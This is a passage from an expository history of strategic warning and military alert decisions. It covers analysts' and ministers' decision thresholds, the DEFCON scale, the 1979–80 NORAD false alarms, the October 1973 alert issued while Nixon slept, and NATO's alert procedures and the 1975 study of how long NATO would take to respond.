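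### Why a producer and a consumer can agree and still differ

Suppose that an analyst and a minister both put the probability of attack at 15%. The analyst would lose some credibility through a false alarm, but nine times as much by staying silent before a real attack. His threshold for warning is therefore 10%, and he warns. To act on the warning, the minister would have to call up reservists, pay them and explain himself to parliament. He believes that responding to a real attack would avert four times as much harm as responding to a false alarm would cause, so his threshold is 20%, and he waits. The analyst may conclude that the minister has ignored him, and the minister may think the analyst is an alarmist, even though they agree on the probability of attack.

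When a minister acts on a warning and the threat never materialises, some of the harm falls on the country as well as on him. Jack Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, points out that money, forces and leaders' attention devoted to such a threat are not available for one that does materialise. Other harm, such as embarrassment, falls mainly on the minister and can push his threshold for acting above the one that would be best for the country. The Cipher Brief recommends that senior leaders defend subordinates who acted prudently on sound intelligence, even when the worst did not happen. This would bring the two thresholds closer together, though leaders would have to accept some of the embarrassment themselves.

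An analyst who calls a 15% chance "likely" so that the minister will act is making the minister's decision for him, and the minister has no way of knowing it. The analyst does better to state the probability and the likely damage separately.

### False alarms and the worst case

A low threshold makes false alarms unavoidable. If officials respond to every warning that carries a 10% chance of attack, and that estimate is accurate, about nine in ten responses will prove unnecessary. Ten such warnings in a row would pass without an attack about 35% of the time, so an official who stopped listening after the tenth could easily be dismissing an accurate source.

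In the winter of 1939–40 Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. The deputy head of German military intelligence passed some of the warnings of the attack to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo notes that these warnings were valid when issued, but that the postponements bred disbelief, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940. The people giving the warnings could hardly have withheld them in case Hitler changed his mind again, but their readers might have reacted differently if told that the attack was ready and its date uncertain.

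Officials are sometimes right to lose faith in a source. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a warning should change their estimate of the chance of attack. Suppose the chance is 10% before any warning, and two sources each warn before nine in ten attacks. The first also warns in one in ten quiet periods, so its warning raises the probability to 50%. The second warns in half of all quiet periods, so its warning raises the probability only to about 17%. An official with a threshold of 25% should act on a warning from the first source but wait for more evidence after one from the second. An expensive alert that no attack follows, such as Israel's in May 1973, may also lead officials to give more weight to the expense of the next one.

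A source that always reported the worst case would warn as often in quiet periods as before attacks, so its warnings would leave the official's estimate of the probability of attack at 10%. Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts exist to present the worst case, because analysts who always did so would lose all credibility. But she insisted that they report improbable dangers when the damage could be extreme, including when they had only tenuous evidence that terrorists had a nuclear weapon and were preparing to detonate it in an American city.

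According to Davis, a 1998 commission on missile threats, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, complained that analysts relied too heavily on hard evidence of what hostile governments had already achieved. It wanted them also to assess more alarming possibilities that they could not rule out, so that officials would know the danger if the analysts' main assumptions were wrong. Such assessments are useful for planning defences years ahead, provided that analysts also say how likely each possibility is. Davis quotes a senior policy official's view that most potentially devastating threats begin as unlikely ones. Officials need help choosing which unlikely threats to take seriously, and analysts do not provide it if they describe them all in the same alarming terms.

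### The demand for unambiguous warning

Officials who require unambiguous warning before they respond set their threshold for action close to certainty. A threshold of 95% makes sense only if responding to a false alarm would do nineteen times as much harm as responding to a real attack would prevent. At 99%, the ratio is ninety-nine to one. Few commanders would defend such ratios for sending a fleet to sea, though they might well ask for proof before giving the order.

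Such proof seldom arrives in time. Grabo thought a policy-maker would almost certainly lack unequivocal evidence of the enemy's intentions and timing, and Davis observes that an analyst who waits until the enemy is at the gate has usually waited too long. Delay also reduces *B*, because a response that begins an hour before the attack saves less than one that begins a week before. Requiring near certainty is reasonable when the response is irreversible and a false alarm would itself start a war, as with launching nuclear missiles on a report of incoming ones, but it is a poor standard for a reversible step such as recalling crews from leave.

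## Preparing the response in advance: DEFCON and the president

Alert levels let a military prepare its response before a warning arrives. Military staffs group steps that belong together, such as recalling crews, loading aircraft and sealing missile bunkers, and give each group a number. An official who receives a warning judges how serious the danger is and chooses a number, and each unit carries out plans it already has. The first steps take little effort and can be reversed, so a less serious warning is enough to justify them.

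### The DEFCON scale

Until 1959, readiness conditions varied from one command to the next. Officials recognised that this could cause great confusion in an emergency, according to a history kept by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. A joint air-defence exercise called Top Hand had already produced mix-ups, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3*. On 25 August 1959 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a single scale of Defense Readiness Conditions, or DEFCONs, which took effect on 1 November. They wrote in a memorandum, quoted in The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), that a uniform system was essential for "timely, accurate and clear direction" of the commands below them.

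The levels become more urgent as the numbers fall to DEFCON 1. Each level has a separate name for exercises, so that nobody mistakes a drill for a real alert. The definitions in the table follow the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*.

| Level | Exercise name | Meaning | What it involved in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal peacetime readiness | Routine duty |
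| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness, with more intelligence work and tighter security | The usual state of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, for much of the Cold War |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Readiness above normal | In 1973, launch keys out of their safes, more bombers armed and ready, leave cancelled |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | A further increase, short of the maximum | Helicopter evacuation of White House staff, under plans they later described |
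| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness | American interceptors free to carry nuclear weapons over Canada |

Beyond DEFCON 1 lay a Defense Emergency, which meant that a senior commander had confirmed an attack.

The last entry in the table shows that declaring an alert level could bring a political permission into effect as well as assign a military task. Canada and the United States had agreed in 1959 that American interceptors could cross the border with nuclear air-to-air weapons once NORAD's commander declared what NORAD then called Air Defense Readiness, its equivalent of DEFCON 1. Because the two governments had settled this delicate question in peacetime, the commander did not have to ask them for permission while bombers approached.

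*Smithsonian magazine* collected recollections of the worldwide move to DEFCON 3 in October 1973. Bruce Blair was on duty in an underground missile launch centre in Montana when a coded message came over the loudspeaker. He and his fellow officer decoded it, checked that the blast doors were shut, took their launch keys and code cards from two safes and laid them on the console. The keys stayed there for the whole alert. Blair said this saved a little time, guarded against an officer forgetting the combination to his padlock and put the crew in the right frame of mind. On Guam, one bomber crew prepared two extra B-52s for other crews and then stood by a third. In the Mediterranean, the order changed little because American and Soviet warships were already shadowing each other.

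Readiness also wore people out, and an alert that lasts too long can leave forces less fit to fight than when it began. At a base in New Hampshire, a two-man bomber crew received their secret war orders at seven in the morning. Neither man was allowed to hold the orders without the other present, so neither could sleep or go to the bathroom alone until the aircraft was formally on alert that evening. By then they had slept less than two of the previous 36 hours.

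At the direction of the White House, the Joint Chiefs could alert every command, a single command or one region. Commanders could also raise the readiness of their own units. *Smithsonian magazine* counts at least a dozen limited alerts since 1959 but only four worldwide ones, in May 1960, October 1962, October 1973 and September 2001. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the trimming of a tree, the Ford White House put only the forces in Korea on DEFCON 3. The alert readied the aircraft and artillery that would protect a second attempt to cut the tree, and showed North Korea that the Americans intended to carry it out.

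Under an arrangement that took effect on 2 October 1959, the American and Canadian chiefs of staff, in consultation with their political leaders, had to agree before NORAD raised its readiness in a period of international tension with overriding political significance. This partly addressed the fear G. G. Crean had expressed in Ottawa five years earlier, that commanders in Colorado Springs would call an alert on evidence Canada had not seen.

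A declared DEFCON level bound every command it covered, but no rule required the president to raise the level, even after he read a grave warning of Soviet attack. Others could also change the level without his participation. A White House chart from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University, lists whom to telephone in various emergencies. For a DEFCON change, a duty officer was to notify the national security adviser, the director of the White House Military Office and several others, but the entry in the column for connecting the president to a conference call is "Not Applicable". The chart provided for a conference that he might join only for DEFCON 1 or a declared emergency of similar gravity.

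DEFCON therefore met one requirement of a good warning arrangement, that measures be ready, but not the requirement that somebody decide whether to use them. A president could keep putting off a decision after a strategic warning, which he could not do once missiles were in the air.

### The minutes available

Warning time shrank as weapons changed. Before long-range missiles, air defence commanders felt certain that their radars would give several hours' notice of Soviet bombers, according to a U.S. Air Force history. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the northern radars of the early 1960s could give about 15 minutes' warning, and that the infrared satellites that followed raised this to between 25 and 30. Submarines could fire from much closer, and a radar system built to watch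 for their missiles gave between three and seven minutes' warning.

Duty officers had to use some of this time to check the report, find the president, connect him and explain what they knew. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Deciding whether to give the order took longer than carrying it out. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, cites an estimate that in the late Cold War crews could launch about 90% of the Minuteman missiles within three minutes of receiving a valid order.

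*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators to the Armed Services Committee, describes three telephone conferences that connected the sensors to the president. The first was a Missile Display Conference, in which duty officers at four command posts compared satellite and radar data: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland. Satellites detect the heat of rocket engines and radars track solid objects, so a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. NORAD's commander then judged whether there was a threat.

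If he thought there might be a threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and began measures to help the forces survive. If the threat persisted, a Missile Attack Conference would bring in the president.

| Conference | Who took part | Was the president on the line? | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the four command posts | No | 3,703 routine, 147 to evaluate possible threats |
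| Threat Assessment | Senior officers and a White House duty officer | No | 4 |
| Missile Attack | All senior officials, including the national security adviser | Yes, though the 1977 chart has him joining when the senior participant asked | None |

Escalation was nearly automatic until the step of calling the president. Under the 1977 chart, a Threat Assessment Conference was to become a Missile Attack Conference immediately if NORAD rated the threat medium or high, but someone senior still had to ask for the president.

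The system left the president out of conferences about rocket tests, atmospheric effects and sensor adjustments because there were thousands of them, more than any president could have joined. But this filtering also meant that he might not hear of a real attack until much of the half-hour had gone, or nearly all of the shorter time available if the missiles came from a submarine.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, was placed in a Threat Assessment Conference. A West Coast radar had reported, with high confidence, that a missile launched from a submarine would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (the SIOP was the American nuclear war plan), Odom (1979) told Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat its confidence and "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon duty officer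 should technically have called a further conference with Brzezinski, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. He considered it but did not, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

Odom was reassured that his own telephone link had worked, but he noted that although the White House could have put Brzezinski and the president on the line instantly, they would have had only uncertain data "on which no confident decision could have been made". Reaching the president was much easier than giving him information he could act on in the same few minutes.

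### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

Five weeks later, on 9 November 1979, a simulated attack entered the live computer system at NORAD, and the warning display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on the explanation that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Meanwhile, a Pentagon duty officer had convened a Threat Assessment Conference, which judged the attack false in under six minutes, so nobody convened a Missile Attack Conference. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time to that judgment at eight minutes.

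Other prepared measures had already begun. Ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, without him or the defence secretary aboard. Brown assured Carter that nobody had activated the nuclear forces, and concluded that the system had corrected its own errors before they could spread.

In a private message to Carter on 14 November, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, called the incident "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially concerned by press reports that top American leaders had not been informed. The Americans took the fact that Carter had not been told as a sign that their screening of warnings had worked, but the Soviets found it alarming that American aircraft could take off in response to a warning of Soviet attack without the knowledge of the only person who could order retaliation.

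The next alarms came from a faulty chip costing 46 cents. NORAD continuously sent test messages to the other command posts, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began putting twos at random among the zeros. After a six-second episode on 28 May 1980, the serious failure came at about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the sequence:

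- Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes its duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines.
- Six minutes after the first false reading, the same display showed 2,020 missiles.
- After twelve minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200. The duty officer convened a Missile Display Conference and then raised it to a Threat Assessment Conference.
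- NORAD reported that there was no attack, because its sensors had detected nothing.
- After 32 minutes the Threat Assessment Conference ended, and a minute later so did the bomber alert.

The duty officers had known almost from the beginning that the data was probably wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon officer called the Threat Assessment Conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But convening the conference also triggered other measures, which were designed for war. In the Pacific, the regional airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

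Carter was not on the call. Two days later he saw a fact sheet about the incident and sent it back with two questions, as a covering memorandum by Brzezinski (1980) records. The fault returned on the afternoon of 6 June, while technicians were trying to reproduce it. Bomber crews started their engines again, but the officers had learned from the first episode and did not go beyond a Missile Display Conference.

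Robert Gates, who worked for Brzezinski, recounted in his memoirs an often repeated story about a call Brzezinski received from Odom at three in the morning. Odom first reported some 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to 9 November 1979, and Gates's explanation, an exercise tape in the computer, matches the false alarm that day. The hour and the jump from hundreds to thousands fit 3 June 1980 better, so the story may combine two alarms. In either case, Brzezinski waited for confirmation before waking the president, which left the president almost no time to decide.

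NORAD then installed a display of the data it was sending to the other posts, which it had previously been unable to see. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command now told its duty officer to compare NORAD's figures with the sensors' own data before alerting crews. According to a military record published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs issued procedures on 12 and 27 June against moving forces on unconfirmed computer-generated threat data. Each change made a needless response less likely but would briefly delay a necessary one. Brown told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause officers to ignore a real one.

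Assessments differ on how reassuring these incidents are. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war and that people had correctly overruled machines. They also wondered whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack if it had come just after stray data. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that officials blamed a chip or a tape for faults in the whole system's design, and that the same alarm during a crisis, or alongside a Soviet missile test, might have produced a more dangerous reaction. Both alarms came when no Soviet attack seemed imminent, so they are poor evidence of what duty officers would do if they already expected one.

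Blair, who became a critic of nuclear command after leaving the Air Force, thought that plans made in the late 1970s to launch missiles while under attack had weakened the safeguards. Ford rightly replies to critics like Blair that an option to launch on warning is not a policy of doing so. The United States also kept submarines that could retaliate after an attack, which gave a president some reason to wait. But launching on warning was an option only if a president could choose it within minutes, and no exercise could show how he would choose.

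### When the president could not act

The president might be travelling, ill or already dead when the call came. The Constitution puts the vice president next in line, and the Presidential Succession Act of 1947 continues with the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and then the cabinet. The Twenty-fifth Amendment, ratified in 1967, covers a president who is alive but cannot do the job. He can hand over his powers in writing, or the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to serve. These procedures settle who is president, but gathering a majority of the cabinet could easily take longer than a missile's flight.

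The armed forces therefore had their own arrangements. They took orders from the National Command Authority, meaning the president and the defence secretary or their successors. If the Pentagon's command centre was destroyed, the alternate centre in Maryland or the airborne command post could pass on orders. These arrangements did not guarantee that anyone with the authority to give orders would still be alive. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, found that a president in Washington at the time of an attack could either command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, "but not both". The finding appears in a National Security Archive text reposted on the blog *our greatest blessings come to us by way of madness* (2012).

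President Eisenhower had dealt with the problem by delegating authority in advance. In 1956 he authorised the use of nuclear weapons in air defence. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that let certain senior commanders answer an attack with nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach him or anyone entitled to act for him. Detailed instructions for the commanders followed in 1959. The authorisations, which were secret, made it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the president, but they also meant that a commander cut off from Washington might have to judge alone whether an attack was real.

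All these provisions were meant for cases in which an attack had begun or someone had formally taken the president's place. None required anyone to act on a strategic warning if the president was alive and in the building but unable to deal with it.

### The alert of 24–25 October 1973

That situation arose in the last days of the war that Egypt and Syria began against Israel on 6 October. The fullest account is in *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, part of the official history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. A ceasefire had failed, and Israeli forces had encircled Egypt's Third Army. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, had negotiated the ceasefire in Moscow and then privately told the Israelis that he would tolerate some "slippage" in the deadline. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, did not know this.

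President Nixon was in the worst week of the Watergate scandal so far. On 20 October he had forced the dismissal of the special prosecutor who was investigating him, and Democrats were calling for his impeachment. On the evening of the 24th Nixon telephoned Kissinger and said that his enemies wanted to kill him and might succeed. Kissinger thought he was as agitated as he had ever heard him. At 9.35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone.

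Kissinger asked Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, whether he should wake the president, and Haig said no. In a second call Haig told Kissinger that Nixon had "to be a part of everything you are doing", but when Kissinger asked again about waking him, Haig changed the subject to where the meeting should take place. Haig wanted it at the White House, where Kissinger would be acting as the president's adviser and the meeting would appear to have more presidential authority than one at the State Department.

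Seven officials, none of whom held elected office, met in the Situation Room at about 10.40 p.m. There was no vice president, because Spiro Agnew had resigned on 10 October and Gerald Ford was still awaiting confirmation. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that seven Soviet airborne divisions were on alert and that the Soviet airlift of supplies had suddenly stopped, which might mean that the Soviets were preparing the aircraft to carry troops. Analysts had listed indicators of this kind for twenty years. Kissinger and Schlesinger also believed that Moscow was taking advantage of a crippled president, and wanted to show that Washington could still respond.

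On Schlesinger's direction, Moorer ordered American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3 at 11.41 p.m. Just after midnight the group moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52s from Guam and alerted the 82nd Airborne Division. Messages also went out in Nixon's name. The State Department's Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* lists one to President Sadat of Egypt at 11.55 p.m. and the reply to Brezhnev, delivered to the Soviet embassy at 5.40 a.m. The reply warned that unilateral Soviet action would have "incalculable consequences".

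Haig told Nixon about all this in the morning, and Kissinger briefed him at eight. Nixon approved. At a press conference on 26 October, he said he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight", which was after Moorer had issued it. The Nixon Library (2023) still credits him with the order. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), Nixon wrote that he had heard about Brezhnev's message from Haig and had asked for a meeting to plan a firm reaction, perhaps including "the shock of a military alert". Schlesinger remembered Haig occasionally leaving the room and returning to say what the president had or had not agreed to. The official history suggests that Haig was pretending to the others that he was consulting Nixon, or that Schlesinger misremembered to protect the idea that the president had been in charge.

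The group did reasonably well as a working substitute for the president. It chose a prepared and reversible measure about two hours after the letter arrived, and Strategic Air Command was back at its normal level on 26 October. The defence secretary, who belonged to the National Command Authority, directed the order. The 1977 chart, though from a later administration, suggests that a move to DEFCON 3 did not normally require the president to join the call. Kissinger later praised his colleagues for carrying the country through a "crisis of authority" with rare decisiveness. Brezhnev's letter may not have been the only reason for alarm. The news agency JTA reported that declassified CIA briefings attributed the alert to signs of a Soviet nuclear shipment to Egypt, though the order followed the letter too closely for the shipment to have been the only cause.

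The case for calling it a lapse of authority is that Nixon was within reach, but the officials chose not to involve him because they judged him unfit to take part. The Constitution gives that judgement to the vice president and cabinet, and the procedure was unavailable because there was no vice president. The officials then threatened a nuclear power in Nixon's name. Keeping him at a distance seems to have been a habit already. According to National Security Archive material, Kissinger had urged Haig on the first day of the war to keep Nixon in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves".

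Kissinger dominated the meeting, and his private message to the Israelis had helped cause the crisis. A president, or anyone else with the standing to question him, might have asked why Brezhnev felt deceived. Instead, the group guessed that hard-liners had forced Brezhnev to make the threat and that he was exploiting Watergate. According to the official history, Brezhnev had added the threat himself as a bluff, had no serious plans to intervene and barely understood Watergate. Radchenko (2018), in *Brezhnev and Nixon*, interprets the newer evidence as showing bad crisis management rather than a Soviet plan to undermine American influence.

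The alert was defensible given what the officials knew that night. Leaving Nixon asleep is harder to defend, because a worldwide alert could have been the first of several decisions. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in reply, but he refused and chose to let Nixon "cool down". If Brezhnev had agreed, the seven men in the Situation Room would have needed a decision within hours on whether to send American troops to face Soviet ones. Only Nixon was entitled to make that decision, and they would have had to wake him and tell him about a confrontation that had already started.

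## Getting from a commander's warning to an allied decision in NATO

An American president could put his forces on alert by himself, and in October 1973 his officials did so without him. SACEUR, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, could not do this on his own. Most of his troops stayed under their own governments' command until those governments handed them over. NATO had fifteen members in 1962, and their representatives on the North Atlantic Council had to consult their governments before the main preparations for war could begin.

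### The alert system in 1962

NATO's *Study on Alert Measures in Support of Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962), a top-secret paper by the officers of the Standing Group, describes the arrangements. If the Soviet Union or East Germany blocked the Western powers' access to West Berlin, the officers wanted NATO's forces to be ready before the West responded.

The alert system had three parts. The Formal Alert System was for a crisis that built up gradually, and it took the alliance from peace to war through Simple, Reinforced and General Alerts. The State of Military Vigilance was for a delicate period in international relations, and consisted of purely military precautions that forces could keep up for a fairly long time without ill effects. The Counter-Surprise Military System was for an attack with little or no warning. Aldrich (2008), in *Intelligence within BAOR and NATO's Northern Army Group*,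 dates this last part to March 1959 and explains that it had two states, Orange for warning of an attack within 36 hours and Scarlet for warning of one within an hour.

The major commanders in the table are SACEUR and his counterparts for the Atlantic and the Channel.

| Alert | Who could declare it | Consent required |
|---|---|---|
| Military Vigilance | The major commanders | None at the time, within the authority each government had delegated in advance |
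| Simple Alert | The major commanders and, in a sudden emergency, their immediate subordinates | Governments, through their permanent representatives on the Council; in a sudden emergency, delegated authority was enough |
| Reinforced Alert | The major commanders | Governments, through their representatives; if there was no time for that, each government concerned, with the Standing Group consulted |
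| General Alert | The Council, or the representatives acting individually for their governments | The governments themselves made the decision |
| State Orange | The major commanders and their immediate subordinates | None at the time, within delegated authority |
| State Scarlet | The same commanders and, if the nations concerned had agreed, those of army groups, tactical air forces and comparable naval forces | None at the time, within delegated authority |

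Commanders could act alone when time was very short or the measures were purely military. A Reinforced Alert always needed the approval of governments, however urgent the situation, because it involved steps that few elected governments would have left to a foreign general. The Standing Group's selection of Reinforced Alert measures included mobilising reserve units, placing national forces under SACEUR's operational command, preparing to evacuate the inhabitants of some areas, censoring private communications and, if necessary, giving the military control over the police.

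SACEUR could ask for these measures, but the procedure set no deadline for the Council's answer. He was obligated to decide on the precautions within his delegated authority. For the rest, his role was closer to supplying warnings to fifteen governments.

Commanders had to negotiate for delegated authority. In March 1960 General Alfred Ward commanded the Northern Army Group, which would have defended the northern half of West Germany with a British, a West German, a Dutch and a Belgian corps. Much of the Dutch and Belgian corps was based well to the rear in peacetime. As Aldrich recounts, Ward asked the four defence ministries to let him move units towards their battle positions on a counter-surprise alert, and to let him assume his full wartime powers under State Orange or Scarlet. All four hesitated, because full command before a war might include the authority to open fire. They eventually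 agreed that the wartime chain of command would take effect with the counter-surprise procedures, partly because the Americans pressed them to protect the nuclear units that would have to deploy early. Governments would evidently give up some control in advance if a commander specified what he wanted it for.

### National reservations

A national reservation was a member's refusal to let an alert measure take effect without its fresh consent. A government could approve a Simple Alert and still hold back particular measures, so the same declaration might start trains moving in one country but not in another.

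The Standing Group thought the consequences extremely serious. Commanders would not know in advance whether or when a reserved measure would begin, and their inquiries would overload the signals network just as operations were starting. Countries would begin the same measure at different times, which could cause serious disorder if the measure involved moving large numbers of troops. Delay would endanger the call-up of units and the preparation of bridges and roads for demolition. Supply measures often took a long time, so a late start could leave forces short of supplies. The officers singled out the measure that gave NATO's commanders operational command, because the commanders had no authority to deploy the forces until it took effect.

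Many measures took several days to become effective, so a government that planned to lift its reservations once the danger was clear might do so too late. The officers warned that lifting them at the last minute "may well prove disastrous".

The officers left governments their right of consent, but asked each one to drop the reservations it could do without and to tell the commanders in what circumstances it would lift the others. The Council was to arrange a quick way to approve the most important measures. Thirteen years after the alliance was founded, its military planners could not assume that someone in each capital would be ready to answer SACEUR at night. They wanted defence ministries and the Council to write any emergency procedures they still lacked, so that they could work around the clock in a crisis, and to test those procedures frequently.

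### A refusal and a change of wording

General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, discussed a NATO alert with Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, on 22 October 1962, the day President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. Macmillan recorded in his diary that Washington had been urging an alert. An alert would have required a royal proclamation and the call-up of reservists in Britain. Macmillan told Norstad that Britain would not agree to one at that stage. He said that mobilisation had sometimes caused wars and that the extra forces would have no military significance. Norstad agreed, and thought that the other NATO members would too.

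Macmillan had decided to wait, for fairly good reasons. The confrontation was at sea on the far side of the Atlantic, and British reservists could do little about it. But the Soviet Union might have answered American pressure on Cuba with pressure on Berlin, and then any measure that needed several days to take effect would have started late.

The Standing Group was finishing its paper on Berlin that same week, and the drafts differ on how much SACEUR could do alone. In the first version, dated 23 October, SACEUR "might declare a Simple Alert" once the Western powers had decided to test Soviet intentions by sending a probe towards Berlin. If the probe was by air, he might also declare State Orange. The revised version of 28 October said he "might forthwith request authority to declare" a Simple Alert, and it dropped State Orange from that stage of the plan. The first version also asked governments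 to count their agreement to the Berlin plans as agreement to lift the necessary reservations. The revision asked only for an understanding that the plans depended on timely alerts.

The revised paper gives no reason for these changes, but they brought the Berlin plans into line with the general rule, stated in both versions, that governments normally approved a Simple Alert before a commander declared it.

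### The 1975 study of NATO's delay

The studies and war games agency of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff asked Decisions and Designs, the firm behind the decision-analysis handbook, on what day NATO would go to Reinforced Alert if the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, mobilised for 30 days and then attacked. Brown, Kelly and colleagues (1975), in *The Timeliness of a NATO Response to an Impending Warsaw Pact Attack*, divided the delay before the alert into two periods. The first ran from the start of Pact mobilisation until SACEUR recommended the alert, and the second from his recommendation until the Council approved it.

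The study estimated SACEUR's delay using a script of the intelligence reports he might receive each day, beginning four days before mobilisation. In the script, East–West relations were already deteriorating. Unusual supply activity came first, then movements of ground forces, and finally a break in diplomatic relations between Washington and Moscow. Six experienced intelligence analysts played SACEUR's staff. For each day, they judged from the reports so far how likely the Pact was to attack. Their combined estimate was 11% at the beginning of the script, 19% on the day mobilisation began, 53% a week later and 98% on the day before the attack. They were less accurate about timing. On the first day of mobilisation, they thought it had been under way for nine days.

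Senior officers with command experience then supplied the values that SACEUR might attach to the possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| No attack, and NATO does not mobilise | 1,000 |
| No attack, but NATO mobilises (a false alarm) | 995 |
| Attack, with NATO fully mobilised for 30 days | 100 |
| Attack, with NATO not mobilised | 0 |

A false alarm lost 5 points, and full readiness earned 100 points if the attack came. Partial readiness scored somewhere in between, depending on how long each side had been mobilising.

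For each day, Brown and colleagues compared mobilising at once with waiting. They assumed that if NATO waited, it would still mobilise some days later if the Pact was going to attack, and that there was a 5% chance it would mobilise even if no attack was coming. The average value of waiting when no attack was coming was therefore 999.75.

On day 0, the first day of Pact mobilisation, the sums were:

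- Mobilise today: 0.19 × 89.9 + 0.81 × 995 ≈ 823.0
- Wait: 0.19 × 77.6 + 0.81 × 999.75 ≈ 824.5

Waiting was slightly better. By day 7 the higher probability of attack had reversed the order:

- Mobilise today: 0.53 × 78.2 + 0.47 × 995 ≈ 509.1
- Wait: 0.53 × 73.8 + 0.47 × 999.75 ≈ 509.0

This was the first day on which mobilising came out ahead, though by only a tenth of a point.

In the study, SACEUR should wait until an attack was more likely than not, even though readiness counted twenty times as much as avoiding a false alarm, because he would lose little by postponing the decision. On day 7, waiting would lose only 4.4 points of readiness if the attack came, and would save 4.75 points on average if it did not. If he had to mobilise now or never, the formula would put his threshold at about 5%, and the analysts' estimate was above that before the Pact had begun to mobilise.

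That reasoning suits a commander who can mobilise whenever he chooses. SACEUR had to allow time for the Council to decide, and Brown and colleagues acknowledged that he might recommend an alert earlier if he expected a delay. They calculated when he would want NATO to mobilise, but he ought to ask before that day.

The result also depended heavily on the penalty assigned to a false alarm, and Brown and colleagues called the figure they used controversial. SACEUR might believe that one or two false alarms would destroy NATO as a political alliance, or that a needless alert would do almost no harm because the allies would credit it with having discouraged an attack. With the other figures unchanged, a penalty of 2.5 points on the thousand-point scale would have made mobilising the better choice on day 0, while with a penalty of 10 points, waiting would still have been better on day 7.

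After allowing for such doubts, Brown and colleagues expected SACEUR to recommend a Reinforced Alert no earlier than day 3 or 4 and no later than day 9. Military sources they asked directly gave much the same range.

The analysis relied on informed military judgement rather than a model of the North Atlantic Council, guided partly by the political scientist Graham Allison's work on how bureaucracies reach decisions. Alerts disrupted rail and barge traffic and drew on fuel reserves. Countries near the front would see the danger differently from those further away, and an unstable government might have more doubts than a stable one. Some military experts thought that full mobilisation would mean a third world war. Even the less pessimistic could see that, once NATO had gone through every stage of alert, it could not easily step back unless the Warsaw Pact did so too.

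For these reasons, Brown and colleagues put the Council's approval roughly eight days after SACEUR's recommendation, though they give ten days in one passage. In their illustrative result, SACEUR recommends the alert on about day 7, governments approve it on about day 15, and NATO has 15 days left to mobilise. Given the uncertainties, NATO might have 9 to 21 days.

The study's limits most affect its findings about the Council. In the script, the Pact used no deception and was certain to attack whatever NATO did. An alert could therefore neither deter a war nor provoke one, yet governments would have argued mainly about those two possibilities. Brown and colleagues suggested showing the script to people from other member countries to learn how they judged the evidence and the harm a premature alert could do. Until someone did that, the eight days were an informed guess about how foreign cabinets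 would behave. The study's finding that the Council would be slower than SACEUR is more reliable than its estimates of how many days either would take.

### How much warning NATO expected

American intelligence agencies estimated how much time a warning would give. Two of their joint estimates, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warsaw Pact Concepts and Capabilities for Going to War in Europe* (1978) and *Warning of War in Europe* (1984), can be compared directly. Both measure Pact forces in fronts, the large formations into which the Pact would have organised its armies in wartime. The times assume that the Pact began from its normal peacetime state.

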